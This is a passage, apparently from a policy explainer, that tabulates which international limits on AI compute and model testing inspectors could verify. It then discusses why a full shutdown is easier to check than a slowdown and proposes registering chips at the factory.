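|---|---|
| A complete shutdown of a declared data centre | Yes, by watching its power supply |
| A cap on the chips at declared sites | Yes, if they can enter and count |
| A ban on undeclared sites of 10,000 chips or more | Mostly, unless a state hides them well |
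| A limit of 10^26 operations at declared sites | Roughly, with intrusive access or slow links between groups of chips |
| A limit of 10^24 or 10^25 operations everywhere | No, because a small hidden site could break it |
| Safety tests on open-weight models | Yes, by downloading and testing them |
| Safety tests on closed models | Partly, if inspectors can watch |
| Safety tests on models that a developer keeps secret | No |
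| A ban on certain kinds of research | Only through informants and partial checks |

A complete stop is easier to check than a slower pace. An inspector can see that a data centre has no power, but needs to understand its workload in detail to know that it is training models at half speed. However, stopping a data centre would cut off its customers, so governments would probably want to let existing models keep running. They would then need a reliable way to tell running a model from training one.

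The two governments could start preparing for inspections without first agreeing on any limit. The most urgent step would be to register chips as they leave the factory, because factories keep making more, and inspectors would later have to track down any that were not registered.
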